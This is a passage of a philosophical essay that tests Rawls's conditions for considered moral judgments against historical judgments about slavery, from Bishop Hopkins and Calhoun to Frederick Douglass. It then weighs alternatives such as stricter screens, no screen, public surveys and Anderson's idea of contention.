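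Excluding any of these judgments for self-interest requires a broad reading of the condition. Aristotle earned nothing by concluding that some people are natural slaves, and Jefferson's plan would have cost slaveholders a good deal. To exclude their judgments, we have to count owning slaves as a stake in any judgment about slavery. But then being a slave must also count as a stake, and the condition would exclude slaves' judgments about slavery too.

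### Defenders with little or nothing to gain

In 1861 John Henry Hopkins, the Episcopal bishop of Vermont, published a pamphlet called *Bible View of Slavery*. He judged that owning slaves is not in itself a sin. He was not recommending slavery, since ten years earlier he had lectured on the best way to end it. He owned no slaves and lived in a state that had outlawed slavery in 1777. He wrote that his sympathies, education and social position all inclined him against slavery, but that as a Christian he had to accept the authority of the Bible, which allowed it.

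As far as we can tell, he made that judgment calmly, confidently and with nothing obvious to gain. If his account of himself is accurate, his feelings favored the opposite judgment. The 1971 conditions give us no reason to exclude his judgment.

His argument was common, and many people found it hard to answer. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, a lecture on Protestant history, explains that the Bible regulates slavery and never condemns it as such. Abraham bought slaves, and St Paul sent a runaway home. Many Protestants who instinctively disliked slavery felt forced to concede that it might be tolerable in principle.

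Thomas Carlyle, a Scottish essayist who lived by his writing, had no slaves either. In an 1849 magazine essay, after Britain had ended slavery in its West Indian colonies, he argued that the authorities there should force freed black people to work. He gave the argument to an invented speaker, so we cannot be sure how confident he was in every part of it. The tone is openly contemptuous, which ought to worry us, but a person can be contemptuous without being frightened or upset, and Rawls's list does not mention contempt.

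A stranger case is Jacobus Capitein, an African who was enslaved as a child and later freed and educated in the Netherlands. In 1742 he published a defence of slavery that went through five editions within a year. Ryrie describes its argument, that the gospel promises freedom of the spirit and not of the body, as fairly routine. Capitein wanted to preach in Africa, and he knew that slaveholders opposed missionaries because they feared losing their slaves. Reassuring them might have persuaded them to let missionaries in.

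Capitein did have something at stake. That same year he went to Elmina, in modern Ghana, as a minister for the Dutch West India Company, which traded in slaves. Only the governor earned more among the company's staff there. Still, nothing suggests he wrote the book for a salary, and he later tried to resign. Ryrie says most Protestant missionaries responded to slaveholders in much the same way, by arguing that Christian slaves worked harder. The people who cared most about the slaves' souls often worked hardest to defend slavery.

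Most people in Britain also had little to gain from slavery. According to Ryrie, relatively few people profited from the slave trade, and the rest had no personal stake beyond cheap sugar and tobacco. Yet until the late eighteenth century, outright opposition to slavery seemed eccentric. One of its early opponents, the Quaker Benjamin Lay, may well have been less calm than his neighbours. He burst into a meeting in Pennsylvania dressed as a soldier and stabbed a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice.

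### Frederick Douglass's judgment

Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and became one of slavery's most famous critics. He was still legally another man's property when he published his first autobiography in 1845. He then left for Britain, partly to avoid recapture, and supporters there bought his freedom the following year. Until then, he had about as much to gain as anyone from the end of slavery, and he had good reason to be frightened.

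Douglass was also angry. In an 1852 speech about the Fourth of July, he told a largely white audience that the moment needed fire, not light. But the same speech contains a careful argument. He said that Virginia punished 72 crimes with death when a black man committed them, but only two of them when a white man did. Nobody passes such laws for animals, he argued, so Virginia's lawmakers had already admitted that slaves were responsible human beings. If we discard the speech because Douglass was angry, we also discard this argument.

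Some white readers already applied something like a calm condition to black writers. Jefferson complained that Ignatius Sancho, a black Londoner whose letters had been published, was "always substituting sentiment for demonstration". He was criticising Sancho's writing rather than Sancho's opinion of slavery, but a reader who expected sentiment instead of argument from black writers might easily have overlooked Douglass's argument about the Virginia laws.

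Douglass could have waited until he was calm, and he would still have condemned slavery. But waiting could not remove his stake in the question, because he still had relatives in slavery even after his own freedom was bought. On the broad reading of the condition, his judgment would have been excluded until slavery ended.

We could instead use Rechnitzer and Schmidt's more generous test and ask whether Douglass would have condemned slavery if it had not affected him. He passes easily. But Calhoun would have been confident of passing too, since he told the Senate that the South was as rich in "disinterestedness" as any other part of the country.

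The table applies the 1971 conditions, using the broad reading of "stake". "Not shown" means the record does not reveal the person's state of mind.

| Person and judgment | Confident? | Calm? | Nothing to gain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle: slavery is right for some people | Yes, as written | Seems so | No, owned slaves | Excluded |
| Calhoun: slavery is a positive good | Yes, as spoken | Not shown | No, owned slaves | Excluded |
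| Jefferson: black people may be inferior | No, "a suspicion only" | Seems so | No, owned slaves | Excluded |
| Newton, while trading: the trade is acceptable | Not shown | Not shown | No, earned his living from it | Excluded |
| Capitein: Christianity permits slavery | Seems so | Seems so | Unclear | Probably admitted |
| Hopkins: slavery is not in itself a sin | Seems so | Seems so | Yes | Admitted |
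| Carlyle: freed people should have to work | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Possibly admitted |
| Douglass: slavery is wrong | Yes | Often angry | No, formerly enslaved | Excluded |

The ban on personal gain accounts for nearly all the exclusions. It excludes every slaveholder in the table, but also the one person who condemned slavery.

We can estimate the effect of this on a whole society. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 400 are enslaved, 180 belong to slaveholding families and 420 are free people without slaves, roughly the proportions in the Confederate states in 1860. Suppose also, though these opinions are invented, that all the enslaved people oppose slavery, all the slaveholding families support it, and 350 of the other 420 people support it too. Then 530 people, or 53%, support slavery.

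If we exclude everyone with a stake, only the 420 people without one remain, and support rises to 83%. Of those who hold the prejudice, 66% pass (350 of 530), compared with 15% of opponents (70 of 470). If we exclude only the slaveholding families, support falls to 43% (350 of 820). So the condition reduces the prejudice if we apply it only to those who benefit from slavery, but we would already need a reason to treat the two kinds of interest differently.

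### The stricter conditions of 1951

Rawls's earlier conditions, from 1951, would have excluded more of slavery's defenders. A competent judge must be willing to reconsider an opinion, and Calhoun was unwilling even to have his discussed. He warned that "the most unquestionable right may be rendered doubtful" once people treat it as open to debate. This unwillingness would count against him even if he had owned no slaves.

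Jefferson looked for reasons on both sides, and he said that anyone comparing black and white people should make great allowances for differences in education and circumstances. But a competent judge must also try to allow for their own prejudices. Jefferson mentioned the "deep rooted prejudices" of white people only as a political obstacle, and he did not ask whether they had affected his own low opinion of black writers.

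A competent judge also has to settle factual questions by evidence. In her interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson says that enslaved people escaped to the North in a continuous stream, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. She reasonably considers this powerful evidence against the claim that slaves were better off. Calhoun does not mention it when he compares slavery with the European poorhouse.

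Sympathetic knowledge is a less reliable safeguard. Most defenders of slavery probably lacked it, but Capitein defended slavery even though he had been a slave himself and so had the kind of sympathetic knowledge that Rawls valued most.

#### Did anyone get a fair hearing?

Enslaved people rarely had the fair hearing that Rawls required in 1951. Jefferson records that Virginians had thought it better "never to resort to their evidence", and presents this as an improvement on the Romans, who took slaves' testimony under torture. The federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 barred alleged runaways from testifying at the hearings on whether to return them.

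This is a problem for Rawls's method as well as for the people he wanted to screen. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* he expected to find considered judgments in "various aspects of legal procedure" and in common-sense morality. Anyone looking for them in Virginia's legal procedure would have found rules that silenced the people with the most to say about slavery.

White abolitionists struggled to be heard in the South too. In 1835 William Lloyd Garrison organised a mass mailing of antislavery literature to Southerners. Teaching American History's *Speech on Abolition Petitions* explains that postmasters refused to deliver it, with the approval of President Andrew Jackson, who owned slaves. Abolitionists then turned to petitioning Congress. According to the introduction to a reprint of Calhoun's *Speech on Reception of Abolition Petitions*, the House of Representatives adopted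 a "gag rule" in 1836 that shelved discussion of abolition.

At least some people could have heard the arguments against slavery. Jorati (2024) shows that eighteenth-century opponents of slavery had already drawn on natural law, Christian theology, economics and common sense, and had often tried to refute the claim that black people were naturally inferior. Hopkins, in Vermont, could have read these opponents, as well as Douglass.

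Strictly requiring a fair hearing would have excluded some of slavery's opponents too. Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his history of British abolitionism, says none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves. They did use black informants. Ryrie calls Philip Quaque, an African missionary who wrote about the trade from the Gold Coast, "vital" to the British campaign. But relying on people's accounts of suffering does not necessarily mean considering their wishes, and most abolitionists still expected freed people to go on working for others.

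#### Were judges free to decide either way?

In much of the South, people judging slavery lacked the immunity from consequences that Rawls required in 1951, because anyone who condemned it risked punishment. Virginia's 1849 code, for example, allowed up to a year in jail for any free person who said or wrote that owners had no right of property in their slaves, while no such law punished people for defending that right.

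Strictly, this disqualifies public judgments on both sides. A Virginian who praised slavery in 1850 may have been sincere, but he would have had a reason to say the same thing if he weren't. The law could not punish private thoughts, but someone who never hears a neighbour object to slavery may find it easier to feel confident and calm about it, so the penalties could have helped proslavery judgments meet the 1971 conditions.

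The condition of immunity from consequences does not exclude Hopkins, who could have condemned slavery in Vermont without breaking any law. Two other 1951 conditions do exclude him. Rawls wanted intuitive judgments, but Hopkins reached his verdict by consciously applying a principle, the authority of Scripture. Rawls also wanted verdicts on actual conflicts of interest, and Hopkins was writing about slavery in general. But these two conditions would also exclude an abolitionist who condemned all slavery by applying the Golden Rule.

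The agreement condition excludes any judgments about slavery that pass the other conditions. By the 1850s apparently competent Americans disagreed deeply about slavery, so no judgment on it was stable in Rawls's sense. We could restore agreement among competent judges only by showing, case by case, that slavery's defenders were incompetent. That would be easy to show for many of them, but it might be difficult for Hopkins.

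Together, the 1951 conditions would have excluded nearly all the documented support for slavery and nearly all the documented opposition to it. This would have had some value, because it would have prevented a prejudiced majority from passing off its view as data, but it would also have left anyone in 1850 with few judgments on which to base a theory of justice.

### Could argument have corrected the judgments that passed?

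Since later arguments are supposed to correct what the screen lets through, it matters whether arguments about slavery worked.

In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) concluded that the dominant methods of moral philosophy did little to correct slavery's defenders in the American debate. White abolitionists appealed to abstract principles such as the Golden Rule and the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders accepted these principles but disputed what followed from them. Asking slaveholders to imagine themselves as slaves failed for similar reasons, since a master could reply that, if he were a slave, he would want a kind master.

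Anderson found that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either. White people on both sides shared authoritarian, Biblical and racist premises, so someone could reach a coherent position in favour of slavery. Screening individual judgments is a bad way to catch premises this widely shared.

Ryrie's account of the Biblical debate supports the same conclusion. He thinks the proslavery side had the upper hand in debating terms, and that abolitionists increasingly relied on the spirit of the Bible or on their own consciences. Slavery ended in the United States because of a war, not because one side won the argument.

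Even people who opposed slavery could reason badly about it. Anderson's example in the interview is the French philosopher Condorcet, who thought slavery violated human rights but worried about economic collapse and the slaveholders' losses. He proposed to end slavery so gradually that most people born into it at the time would have stayed enslaved for decades. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because any delay would continue to violate those rights. Anderson takes this difference as a sign of bias.

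The 1971 conditions would probably have admitted both of Condorcet's judgments. We see that the judgments are inconsistent only when we compare them, and looking for such conflicts is part of reflective equilibrium. So his case seems to count against the conditions more than against the whole method. He might have defended the difference between the judgments on practical grounds, but he would still have had to explain why those grounds outweighed the slaves' rights.

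#### The objection from Britain

One objection to Anderson is that she draws a general conclusion about moral argument mainly from American history, though she also mentions Condorcet and the gradual emancipations of Latin America. Arguments may have failed in the United States because cotton made slavery so profitable, or because slaveholders had so much power in national politics. Moral argument by outsiders also seems to have worked for animals and young children, who have gained legal protection without organising resistance themselves.

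In Britain, the obvious comparison, the public does not seem to have been immune to moral appeals. Ryrie reports that a petition campaign against the slave trade gathered about 1.5 million signatures between 1787 and 1791, in a population of about 12 million. In 1792 the House of Commons voted 230 to 85 for a bill to abolish the trade. The House of Lords stopped it, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

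Brown's account makes that success harder to interpret. He thinks antislavery feeling was already widespread by the 1780s, perhaps earlier, and that people who learned about the trade were often horrified and then did nothing. He compares them to the many people who now eat meat while half-knowing it is cruel. On his view, the American Revolution created the conditions for a movement. Americans blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so a subject the whole political elite had preferred to avoid became useful to argue about.

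If Brown is right, British abolitionists mainly had to get people to act on a judgment they already partly held, that slavery was wrong, rather than persuade them of it. The campaigners' diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, packed with 454 people, could help do this without introducing a new moral principle, because it showed people what they had preferred not to think about.

This makes the British case weaker evidence against Anderson than it first appears. Her finding concerns people who defended slavery and profited from it, while the British campaign succeeded largely with people who did neither. West Indian slaveholders resisted for decades, and when Parliament abolished slavery itself in 1833, it paid them compensation. The two histories are compatible if argument is less effective on people who profit from the practice in question. That would support Rawls's suspicion of self-interest,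 though it doesn't help with someone like Hopkins.

Other countries add limited evidence because they did not decide independently. British pressure lay behind much of later abolition, though Brown goes too far when he says that no country abolished slavery without the example or force of the British Empire, since enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolt in the 1790s. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, Brown thinks no moral campaign against slavery lasted or succeeded anywhere before the British one. With so few independent cases, we can't be very sure of either Anderson's explanation or her critics'.

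Brown thinks one cause of the change was that eighteenth-century people began to value intense feeling instead of treating emotion as something to control. Rawls's insistence on calm might therefore have excluded some of the judgments that drove the movement. Garrison said he had never hated slavery so intensely as when he heard Douglass speak, and Ryrie attributes Garrison's conversion to meetings with articulate black Americans.

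Abolitionists were not disinterested either. Brown can think of only one, the Quaker Anthony Benezet, who had no other purpose that mattered to him as much as abolition. Thomas Clarkson, whom he considers the most important English campaigner, joined in his early twenties and hoped to make his name. If ambition counts as a stake, we would have to exclude Clarkson's judgment along with the slaveholders'. Brown does not think that mixed motives made these people insincere, and it would be odd to screen out their judgments as if they were.

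### Lincoln's sentence as a fixed point

Lincoln wrote in a letter of April 1864, "If slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong," which Rawls later quoted as a fixed point. Lincoln added that he could not remember a time when he had not thought so.

Lincoln's judgment probably passes the 1971 conditions. He was confident in it, had held it for as long as he could remember, and owned no slaves, although as a wartime president he had a political interest in the question. But Hopkins had published the opposite judgment three years earlier, and that passes too, so a reader in 1864 could not have used these conditions to decide which judgment to rely on. Neither judgment would have counted under the 1951 conditions, because competent people still disagreed.

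The sentence also expresses more than confidence that slavery is wrong, since it implies that Lincoln would have given up any other moral judgment first. A screen tests how someone came to hold a judgment and in what state of mind. It does not rank the judgments that pass, so it cannot give one of them priority over the others.

Lincoln's views suggest that moral judgments become fixed points at different times. The injustice of racial discrimination was a fixed point for Rawls, but in an 1858 debate Lincoln denied that he had ever favoured social and political equality between white and black people. He was running for the Senate and may have said this to win votes, but many white opponents of slavery sincerely opposed such equality. Brown says that just about everyone on the European side believed in racial inferiority in some form. A person could be certain that slavery was wrong and still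 see nothing wrong with discrimination, and conditions on mood, confidence and personal gain would not have revealed what they had missed.

Later history seems to have done much more than the screen to settle the judgment that slavery is wrong. Ryrie says that the wrongness of slavery has been an "utterly fixed reference-point" for Protestants only since the later nineteenth century, and that they had tolerated or defended slavery for generations before then. Brown does not believe today's consensus was inevitable, and thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

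If the consensus was not inevitable, people in a world without abolition might have had a different fixed point, perhaps one closer to Calhoun's. This is uncomfortable, but it does not show that our judgment is an unsupported historical accident, because people can reach a truth through a chain of unlikely events. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests that we look at how a society changed its mind and ask whether it did so by learning something.

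Jefferson and Calhoun had both predicted that ending slavery would lead to the destruction of one race or the other. The Civil War killed more than 600,000 people, but emancipation did not bring the extermination they had feared. Formerly enslaved people could also speak more freely about what slavery had been like. A wide reflective equilibrium is supposed to take facts like these into account, and nobody applying Rawls's conditions in 1837 could have had all of them.

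Emancipation also changed who could pass the screen. After 1865 no American had a legal right to own slaves, so no one had such a right to defend. Douglass no longer had to protect himself or his family from slavery, and his judgment that it was wrong could therefore count as disinterested, decades after he first made it.

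## Stricter screens, no screen, or more kinds of judge

Rawls's 1971 conditions would have admitted Bishop Hopkins's judgment that slavery is not in itself a sin and excluded Frederick Douglass's judgment that it is wrong. Among philosophers who dislike such results, some want a much stricter screen, some would admit every judgment and rely on reflection to sort them out, and others would change whose judgments we collect.

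### Admitting only justified judgments

Richard Brandt objected that adjusting moral beliefs to fit one another might produce only a coherent fiction. His objection depends on the difference between a credible belief and one that somebody merely holds. He argued that making beliefs fit together improves them only if some are already credible for a reason other than their fit with the rest. For example, two witnesses who agree about a road accident support each other because each of them saw it, but agreement between two novels doesn't show that an accident happened.

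Knight thinks Brandt could mean two things. If he means that holding a moral belief is no evidence for it, Knight replies that we can't rule out theories that make moral truth depend on what people believe once they have cleared away distortions. If he means that it is too little evidence, Knight agrees that it is weak. But no observation can show us what is right or wrong, so weak evidence may be all we have. This is a reasonable defence of starting from moral beliefs, but it doesn't help us choose between Hopkins and Douglass. Both men believed what they said, so the evidence for both judgments is equally weak.

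Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath want starting points to have more justification. According to Rechnitzer and Schmidt, they compare reflective equilibrium with biology. Someone who starts with baseless assumptions about fruit flies will end up correcting them if they apply the best scientific methods correctly. But the random killer in Kelly and McGrath's example could apply reflective equilibrium correctly and keep believing that "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly", by adjusting everything else to fit. Kelly and McGrath would therefore use a strong screen that tests starting points for justification. That justification has to come from somewhere other than reflective equilibrium, so they conclude that the interesting question is what makes some starting points more reasonable than others, and how we can recognise them.

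Other philosophers have defended similar rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gerald Gaus, who calls clearly unjustified beliefs "epistemic liabilities" and approves of the advice to drop a belief after looking for evidence and finding none.

This idea is hard to turn into a usable test. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson discusses defining considered judgments as those it is reasonable to start from. This would exclude the sincere judgment that pain doesn't matter if it will happen on a future Tuesday. But McPherson finds the definition nearly vacuous, because almost everyone who thinks moral inquiry can succeed would agree that we should start from reasonable judgments. They disagree about which judgments are reasonable.

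Suppose a Virginia college in 1850 had appointed a panel to decide which judgments about slavery were justified. A defender of slavery could have cited Scripture, Aristotle, and what was then accepted as science about race. An abolitionist who appealed to conscience might have seemed to have much less evidence. To reject the defender's reasons, most panels would have had to give up their members' own beliefs about the Bible and race, and a panel that had already given up those beliefs would have had little need for the screen.

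A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how a strong screen could backfire. Suppose that a share *p* of a society holds a prejudice and that we pick examiners from that society at random. Examiners pass a share *s* of the judgments they agree with and a smaller share *r* of those they disagree with. Holders of the prejudice then pass at the rate *ps* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and opponents at the rate *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*. The holders' advantage is

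(2*p* − 1)(*s* − *r*).

People who hold the prejudice pass the screen more often than its opponents whenever most people hold it and examiners are at all easier on judgments they agree with. If 80% of people hold the prejudice (*p* = 0.8), and examiners pass 90% of the judgments they agree with (*s* = 0.9) and 30% of those they disagree with (*r* = 0.3), then 78% of holders pass and 42% of opponents do. The prejudice's share of judgments rises from 80% before screening to 88% after.

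Kelly and McGrath could answer that a standard can be correct even if nobody around can apply it. McPherson similarly thinks that methods in general can be useful even if people can't always tell whether they are following them. On this view, Hopkins's judgment was unjustified in 1861, whatever his readers thought. That seems right, and it helps us describe his mistake now, but his readers could not have used it to find the mistake.

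Most defenders of reflective equilibrium would refuse to set up the panel. They think that whether Scripture is evidence about slavery is one of the questions we have to answer through reflection. Kenneth Walden calls reflective equilibrium a negative method because it sets no criteria for success in advance.

### Admitting every judgment

Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop even Rawls's weak screen. They point out that any screen needs its own justification. In reflective equilibrium, a rule about evidence is justified only if it fits with everything else we accept, just as a moral principle is. Someone who wants to admit only calm judgments must therefore show that this rule survives reflection that does not already assume it. They conclude that the method does not require a screen, though we might find good reasons to use one for a particular subject. In science, for example, reflection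 might lead us to treat perceptual beliefs as needing no further support unless something challenges them.

They doubt that anyone can make a similar case for screening moral judgments. One reason, which they take from Catherine Elgin, is that several judgments with little credibility can together outweigh a judgment with a lot. Imagine a Virginian in 1840 who is sure that slavery is permissible but has some faint doubts. It bothers him to see a child sold away from her mother. He wonders why the state forbids schools for enslaved people if they can't learn, and why it takes armed patrols to keep them on the plantations if they are contented. A confidence condition applied to one judgment at a time would exclude each of these doubts, but they support one another, and together they might be enough to make him reconsider.

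Rechnitzer and Schmidt also argue that we can get the benefits of a screen without using one if we weigh signs of bias during reflection, as they would weigh anger. If a landlord's judgment on rent control conflicts with other judgments, his interest counts against it. They would keep the term "considered judgment" for judgments people still hold at the end of the process.

T. M. Scanlon agrees with them only in part. Knight quotes his description of the method as a "level playing field" on which principles and judgments of every level of generality compete. According to McPherson, Scanlon thinks this rules out treating one class of considered judgments as the only ones with any initial justification. Excluding a whole class can favor one side of a moral debate before it begins. McPherson's example is that standard forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, would become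 much easier to defend if we trusted plausible general principles over judgments about particular cases. In the debate over slavery, the same policy would have meant discounting people's horror at a particular sale and keeping the general principles, which slaveholders already accepted.

However, Scanlon is talking about judgments that already count as considered, so his refusal to privilege some of them doesn't commit him to admitting judgments people made when they were frightened or stood to gain.

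#### Does a screen save time?

The best practical argument for a screen is that it leaves us fewer judgments to examine. It also lowers the risk that a biased judgment will distract us for so long that we don't reach even a provisional answer.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt's reply that moral philosophers are seldom short of time seems too hasty. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete a wide reflective equilibrium, so everyone who uses the method has to stop early, even without a deadline. McPherson makes a related point about chess. A player with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but an ordinary player who tried this would do much worse than usual. Similarly, admitting every judgment and correcting mistakes later may be good advice for an ideal reasoner but bad advice for us.

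It may also be hard to correct the mistakes later. McPherson argues that the order in which people meet arguments can affect which equilibrium they reach. If so, an early biased judgment could make certain principles look attractive, and a person might keep those principles even after learning about the bias. This worry is realistic because people in the courtroom experiments stayed biased after giving up the roles that had biased them.

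One compromise is to exclude suspect judgments temporarily. We could look for principles without them, then bring them back and see whether they reveal a problem. Scanlon suggests something like this for judgments we don't feel sure of, and we could extend it to judgments people made when they were angry or had something to gain. We would then consider the typist's anger at her manager later, but it would still count. Knight accepts that people may have to take shortcuts, such as keeping only their confident judgments, but he wants them to know what they are giving up.

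### Would reflection remove the prejudice?

The case for dropping the screen is much stronger if reflection removes the judgments a screen should have caught. Rechnitzer and Schmidt think it would almost certainly remove the judgment that we must sometimes kill at random. A person can't keep that judgment just by adjusting everything else to fit. They also have to answer the reasons against it, find principles that cover a wide range of cases, support those principles with background theories, and consider alternatives proposed by people they regard as peers or experts. Many arguments count against killing at random, including those from human rights and the Golden Rule, and it is hard to think of one in its favour whose premises have any credibility.

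Norman Daniels, who developed the idea of wide equilibrium after Rawls, made a similar point about the judgment that it is wrong to inflict pain gratuitously. He said we could give it up only in a vastly altered equilibrium, and that we might have to imagine people quite unlike the ones we know. Rechnitzer and Schmidt add that if random killing did survive, we would have found an explanation of why we were wrong to think it absurd. They compare this case with principles of modern physics that seemed bizarre at first.

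This is a convincing answer about random killing. The case of slavery differs from it at almost every step, as the table shows.

| What should remove the judgment | Killing at random | Slavery, for a white Southerner in the 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| Other people reject it | Virtually everyone does | Most people whose opinions he respected accepted it |
| Nothing credible supports it | Hard to find even one good argument | Biblical passages, theories of race and fear of what freed people would do |
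| Accepted principles count against it | Human rights and the Golden Rule | He accepted the Golden Rule but disputed what it implied |
| Dropping it makes a person's views more coherent | Yes | Often not, since his views on law, property and religion had grown up around it |

Some of the pressures that Rechnitzer and Schmidt rely on could even have protected slavery. They say the search for systematic principles favours giving up idiosyncratic judgments that nothing else supports. But for much of the eighteenth century, the judgment that condemned slavery looked idiosyncratic. They also ask people to consider the views of those they judge to be their peers, but a slaveholder who thought black people incapable of serious thought would not have counted Douglass as a peer.

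Rechnitzer and Schmidt could fairly reply that they never claimed otherwise. They say that their verdict on random killing depends on the moral commitments people actually have, and that the method doesn't guarantee truth. They could add that no slaveholder ever reached a fully wide equilibrium, because the theories of race would not have survived all the evidence. That is a good point about race, but it helps less with Hopkins, who relied on the authority of the Bible.

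People also fail to respond to good arguments. As a teenager, McPherson lost a little money betting on the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, against a friend who had already explained the right answer clearly. He tells the story to support his point that some people might reflect indefinitely and still believe the gambler's fallacy, which is the idea that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely on the next spin. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, following Elgin, answer that a wide enough equilibrium includes the rules of inference that other people have worked out. Those rules only help people who trust whoever worked them out.

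Knight admits that a prejudice may survive in a rationalised form. If people still hold it after the fullest reflection, he thinks very little can be done. But he doesn't count this against reflective equilibrium, because he thinks every other method of justifying moral views has the same problem, including Brandt's own alternative of repeatedly and vividly confronting people's desires with the relevant facts. Knight may be right about any method that one person carries out alone, but other people may notice a prejudice that the person can't see.

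### Seeking out other people and other experiences

Knight says that people should go well beyond argument and undertake any available activity that could offset the biases in their formative experiences. He follows Michael DePaul, who contrasts a conservative version of reflective equilibrium with a radical one. In the conservative version, a person's initial judgments and their strengths settle every revision, so once we have listed them, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. In the radical version, people can change any judgment that reflection gives them reason to change, and experiences other than argument can also play a part. Knight imagines a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives and views of black working-class women. The film contains no philosophy, but it may correct for some of what his upbringing left out.

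But people have to choose these experiences for themselves, and they can correct only for biases they suspect. Calhoun thought his opponents were the ones who needed to learn more, and urged them to look at Europe's poorhouses. DePaul also wants people to avoid experiences that would corrupt their judgment, and a slaveholder could easily have counted abolitionist pamphlets among them. Knight's advice probably works best for people who already worry about being prejudiced. Even so, a film or novel can affect people in ways they did not expect when they chose it, and a list of their own judgments is less likely to do that.

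### Asking the public

Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, proposes that philosophers take their judgments about particular cases from the general public, but choose the principles and make all the adjustments themselves. Her main reason is that philosophers are badly placed to supply judgments that will be used to test principles. A philosopher usually knows which theory a case will help, may have built a career on that theory, and may apply a favourite principle to the case without noticing. Baderin borrows a comparison from Christopher Hitchcock, who points out that scientists often ask people who don't know the aim of an experiment to classify its results.

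One study Baderin cites suggests that the public's judgments about cases are fairly independent of principles. Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols found that people reject the general principle that someone can deserve extra rewards for talents they have by luck. But when the researchers described particular people whose performance differed only because of their natural talents, participants tended to say that the more talented ones deserved more. Baderin sees this inconsistency as a good sign, because it suggests that people respond to the cases directly, though it would be a problem if we wanted a theory from the public.

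Asking many people also makes some of Rawls's conditions easier to apply. Researchers can control the setting in which people answer and use questions to identify those who do not meet the conditions. They can also look for patterns that nobody could find by introspection. For example, if answers to a question about inequality correlate closely with social class, self-interest may be affecting them.

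When the public disagrees, Baderin would start from the majority's judgment. If that judgment conflicts with a plausible principle, she would give it less weight when many people dissent. She argues that a widely shared view is less likely to come from one narrow perspective. That is true only if the people who share the view differ in ways that matter to the question.

In the imagined slave society of 1,000 people, all 400 enslaved people oppose slavery and 530 of the 600 free people support it. If we survey only free people, 88% support slavery, and the judgment in favor of slavery enters the process with a lot of weight. If we survey everyone, support falls to 53%. The judgment is still the starting point, but so many people reject it that the philosopher should be ready to give it up. Baderin's proposal therefore depends heavily on who counts as the public. It would be safer to enter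 both judgments, along with information about who holds each, than to start from the majority's alone.

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit came closer to this in a project she discusses. They interviewed people with experience of disadvantage, and professionals who worked with such people, to help develop a theory of disadvantage. Baderin thinks they asked too much of the public, because they wanted interviewees to contribute principles as well as judgments. She also finds that the interviews changed their framework very little. But the interviews did lead them to add communicating in the local language to their list of what people need to be able to do. Someone who has always spoken the language could easily have missed that, so choosing people for their experience can bring in a judgment that a majority would not supply.

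### Letting the oppressed contest the rules

Elizabeth Anderson would give the people affected by a practice a larger role than being interviewed about it. She thinks that moral principles are tools for settling social conflicts, and that social power and hierarchy bias how people use them. In a talk, Anderson (2013) argued that people learn morally through what she calls contention, in which participants challenge the moral and legal principles that govern how they treat one another.

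Her examples include the aftermath of slavery. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experimenting with systems of free labour. Freed people contested the terms of their work, which helped shape what others understood freedom to mean. Survey designers would probably have asked about wages and hours, since they can ask only the questions they think of. People who refuse to work for others at all can raise a question the designers missed.

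A serious objection is that contention favors whoever is stronger. In the 1870s, white Southerners also challenged the laws that governed how they had to treat black people, and they largely won, often by violence. So Anderson's test for whether a society changed its mind by learning something has to distinguish learning from winning. She thinks systematic biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can help set up a social experiment and interpret its results. White Southerners used violence to keep black people from voting, so their victory fails this test, and we can say so without first assuming that white supremacy is wrong.

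The test isn't completely neutral, though. Aristotle thought that natural slaves could not reason for themselves, so he would have seen no point in asking them to interpret anything. We reject his view when we insist that they take part. But assuming that enslaved people can reason for themselves is a smaller step than assuming that slavery is wrong, and evidence bears on it much more directly. Frederick Douglass's speeches, for example, were good evidence that Aristotle was mistaken.

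Resistance by the oppressed isn't enough on its own either. 80,000 Hours reports Brown's view that slaves in many civilisations periodically attacked slavery, yet no lasting campaign followed before Britain's. Anderson can accept this, since she says only that contention plays a critical role, but this history suggests that other people also have to be willing to learn from such resistance. And not everyone with experience of a practice will condemn it, as Capitein's book shows.

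#### Beings who cannot speak for themselves

Animals, infants and people not yet born can't contest our judgments, so if we rely on the affected parties to expose our prejudices, we may never discover the ones we have about these groups. We are also easily prejudiced about them, because we lose nothing by ignoring them.

If we appointed someone to speak for hens, we would still have to decide whose judgments about hens to trust, which is the problem we started with. A poultry farmer and an animal-welfare campaigner may both sincerely claim to know what is good for hens, and the hens can't tell us which one to appoint.

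Still, a being can provide evidence without language, just as enslaved people did by running away, without needing to explain why. If hens regularly choose a floor covered in litter over a bare cage, their choice is some evidence of what they want, but we still have to judge how much their wants matter compared with the price of eggs.

Future people can't give us even this much. Everyone who judges how much we owe them is alive now and may gain from using up what they will need. Rawls's ban on personal gain, applied broadly, excludes all of these judgments. We probably have to rely more on imagination here, as in the experiments where older people considered who should get a ventilator as if they didn't know their own age. The sympathetic knowledge that Rawls required in 1951 would also help.

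### Can the method settle this dispute?

McPherson thinks that reflective equilibrium can't settle which of these policies to adopt, or any other serious dispute about how to do ethics. The method requires us to consider all reasonable arguments, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides of most methodological disputes, including whether to trust judgments about particular cases and whether some judgments have discreditable causes. So these disputes become more material to reflect on, and we have to resolve them one at a time. Rechnitzer and Schmidt's view of screening seems to support him. They say that we must justify any screen by reflection, but they don't say what we will conclude.

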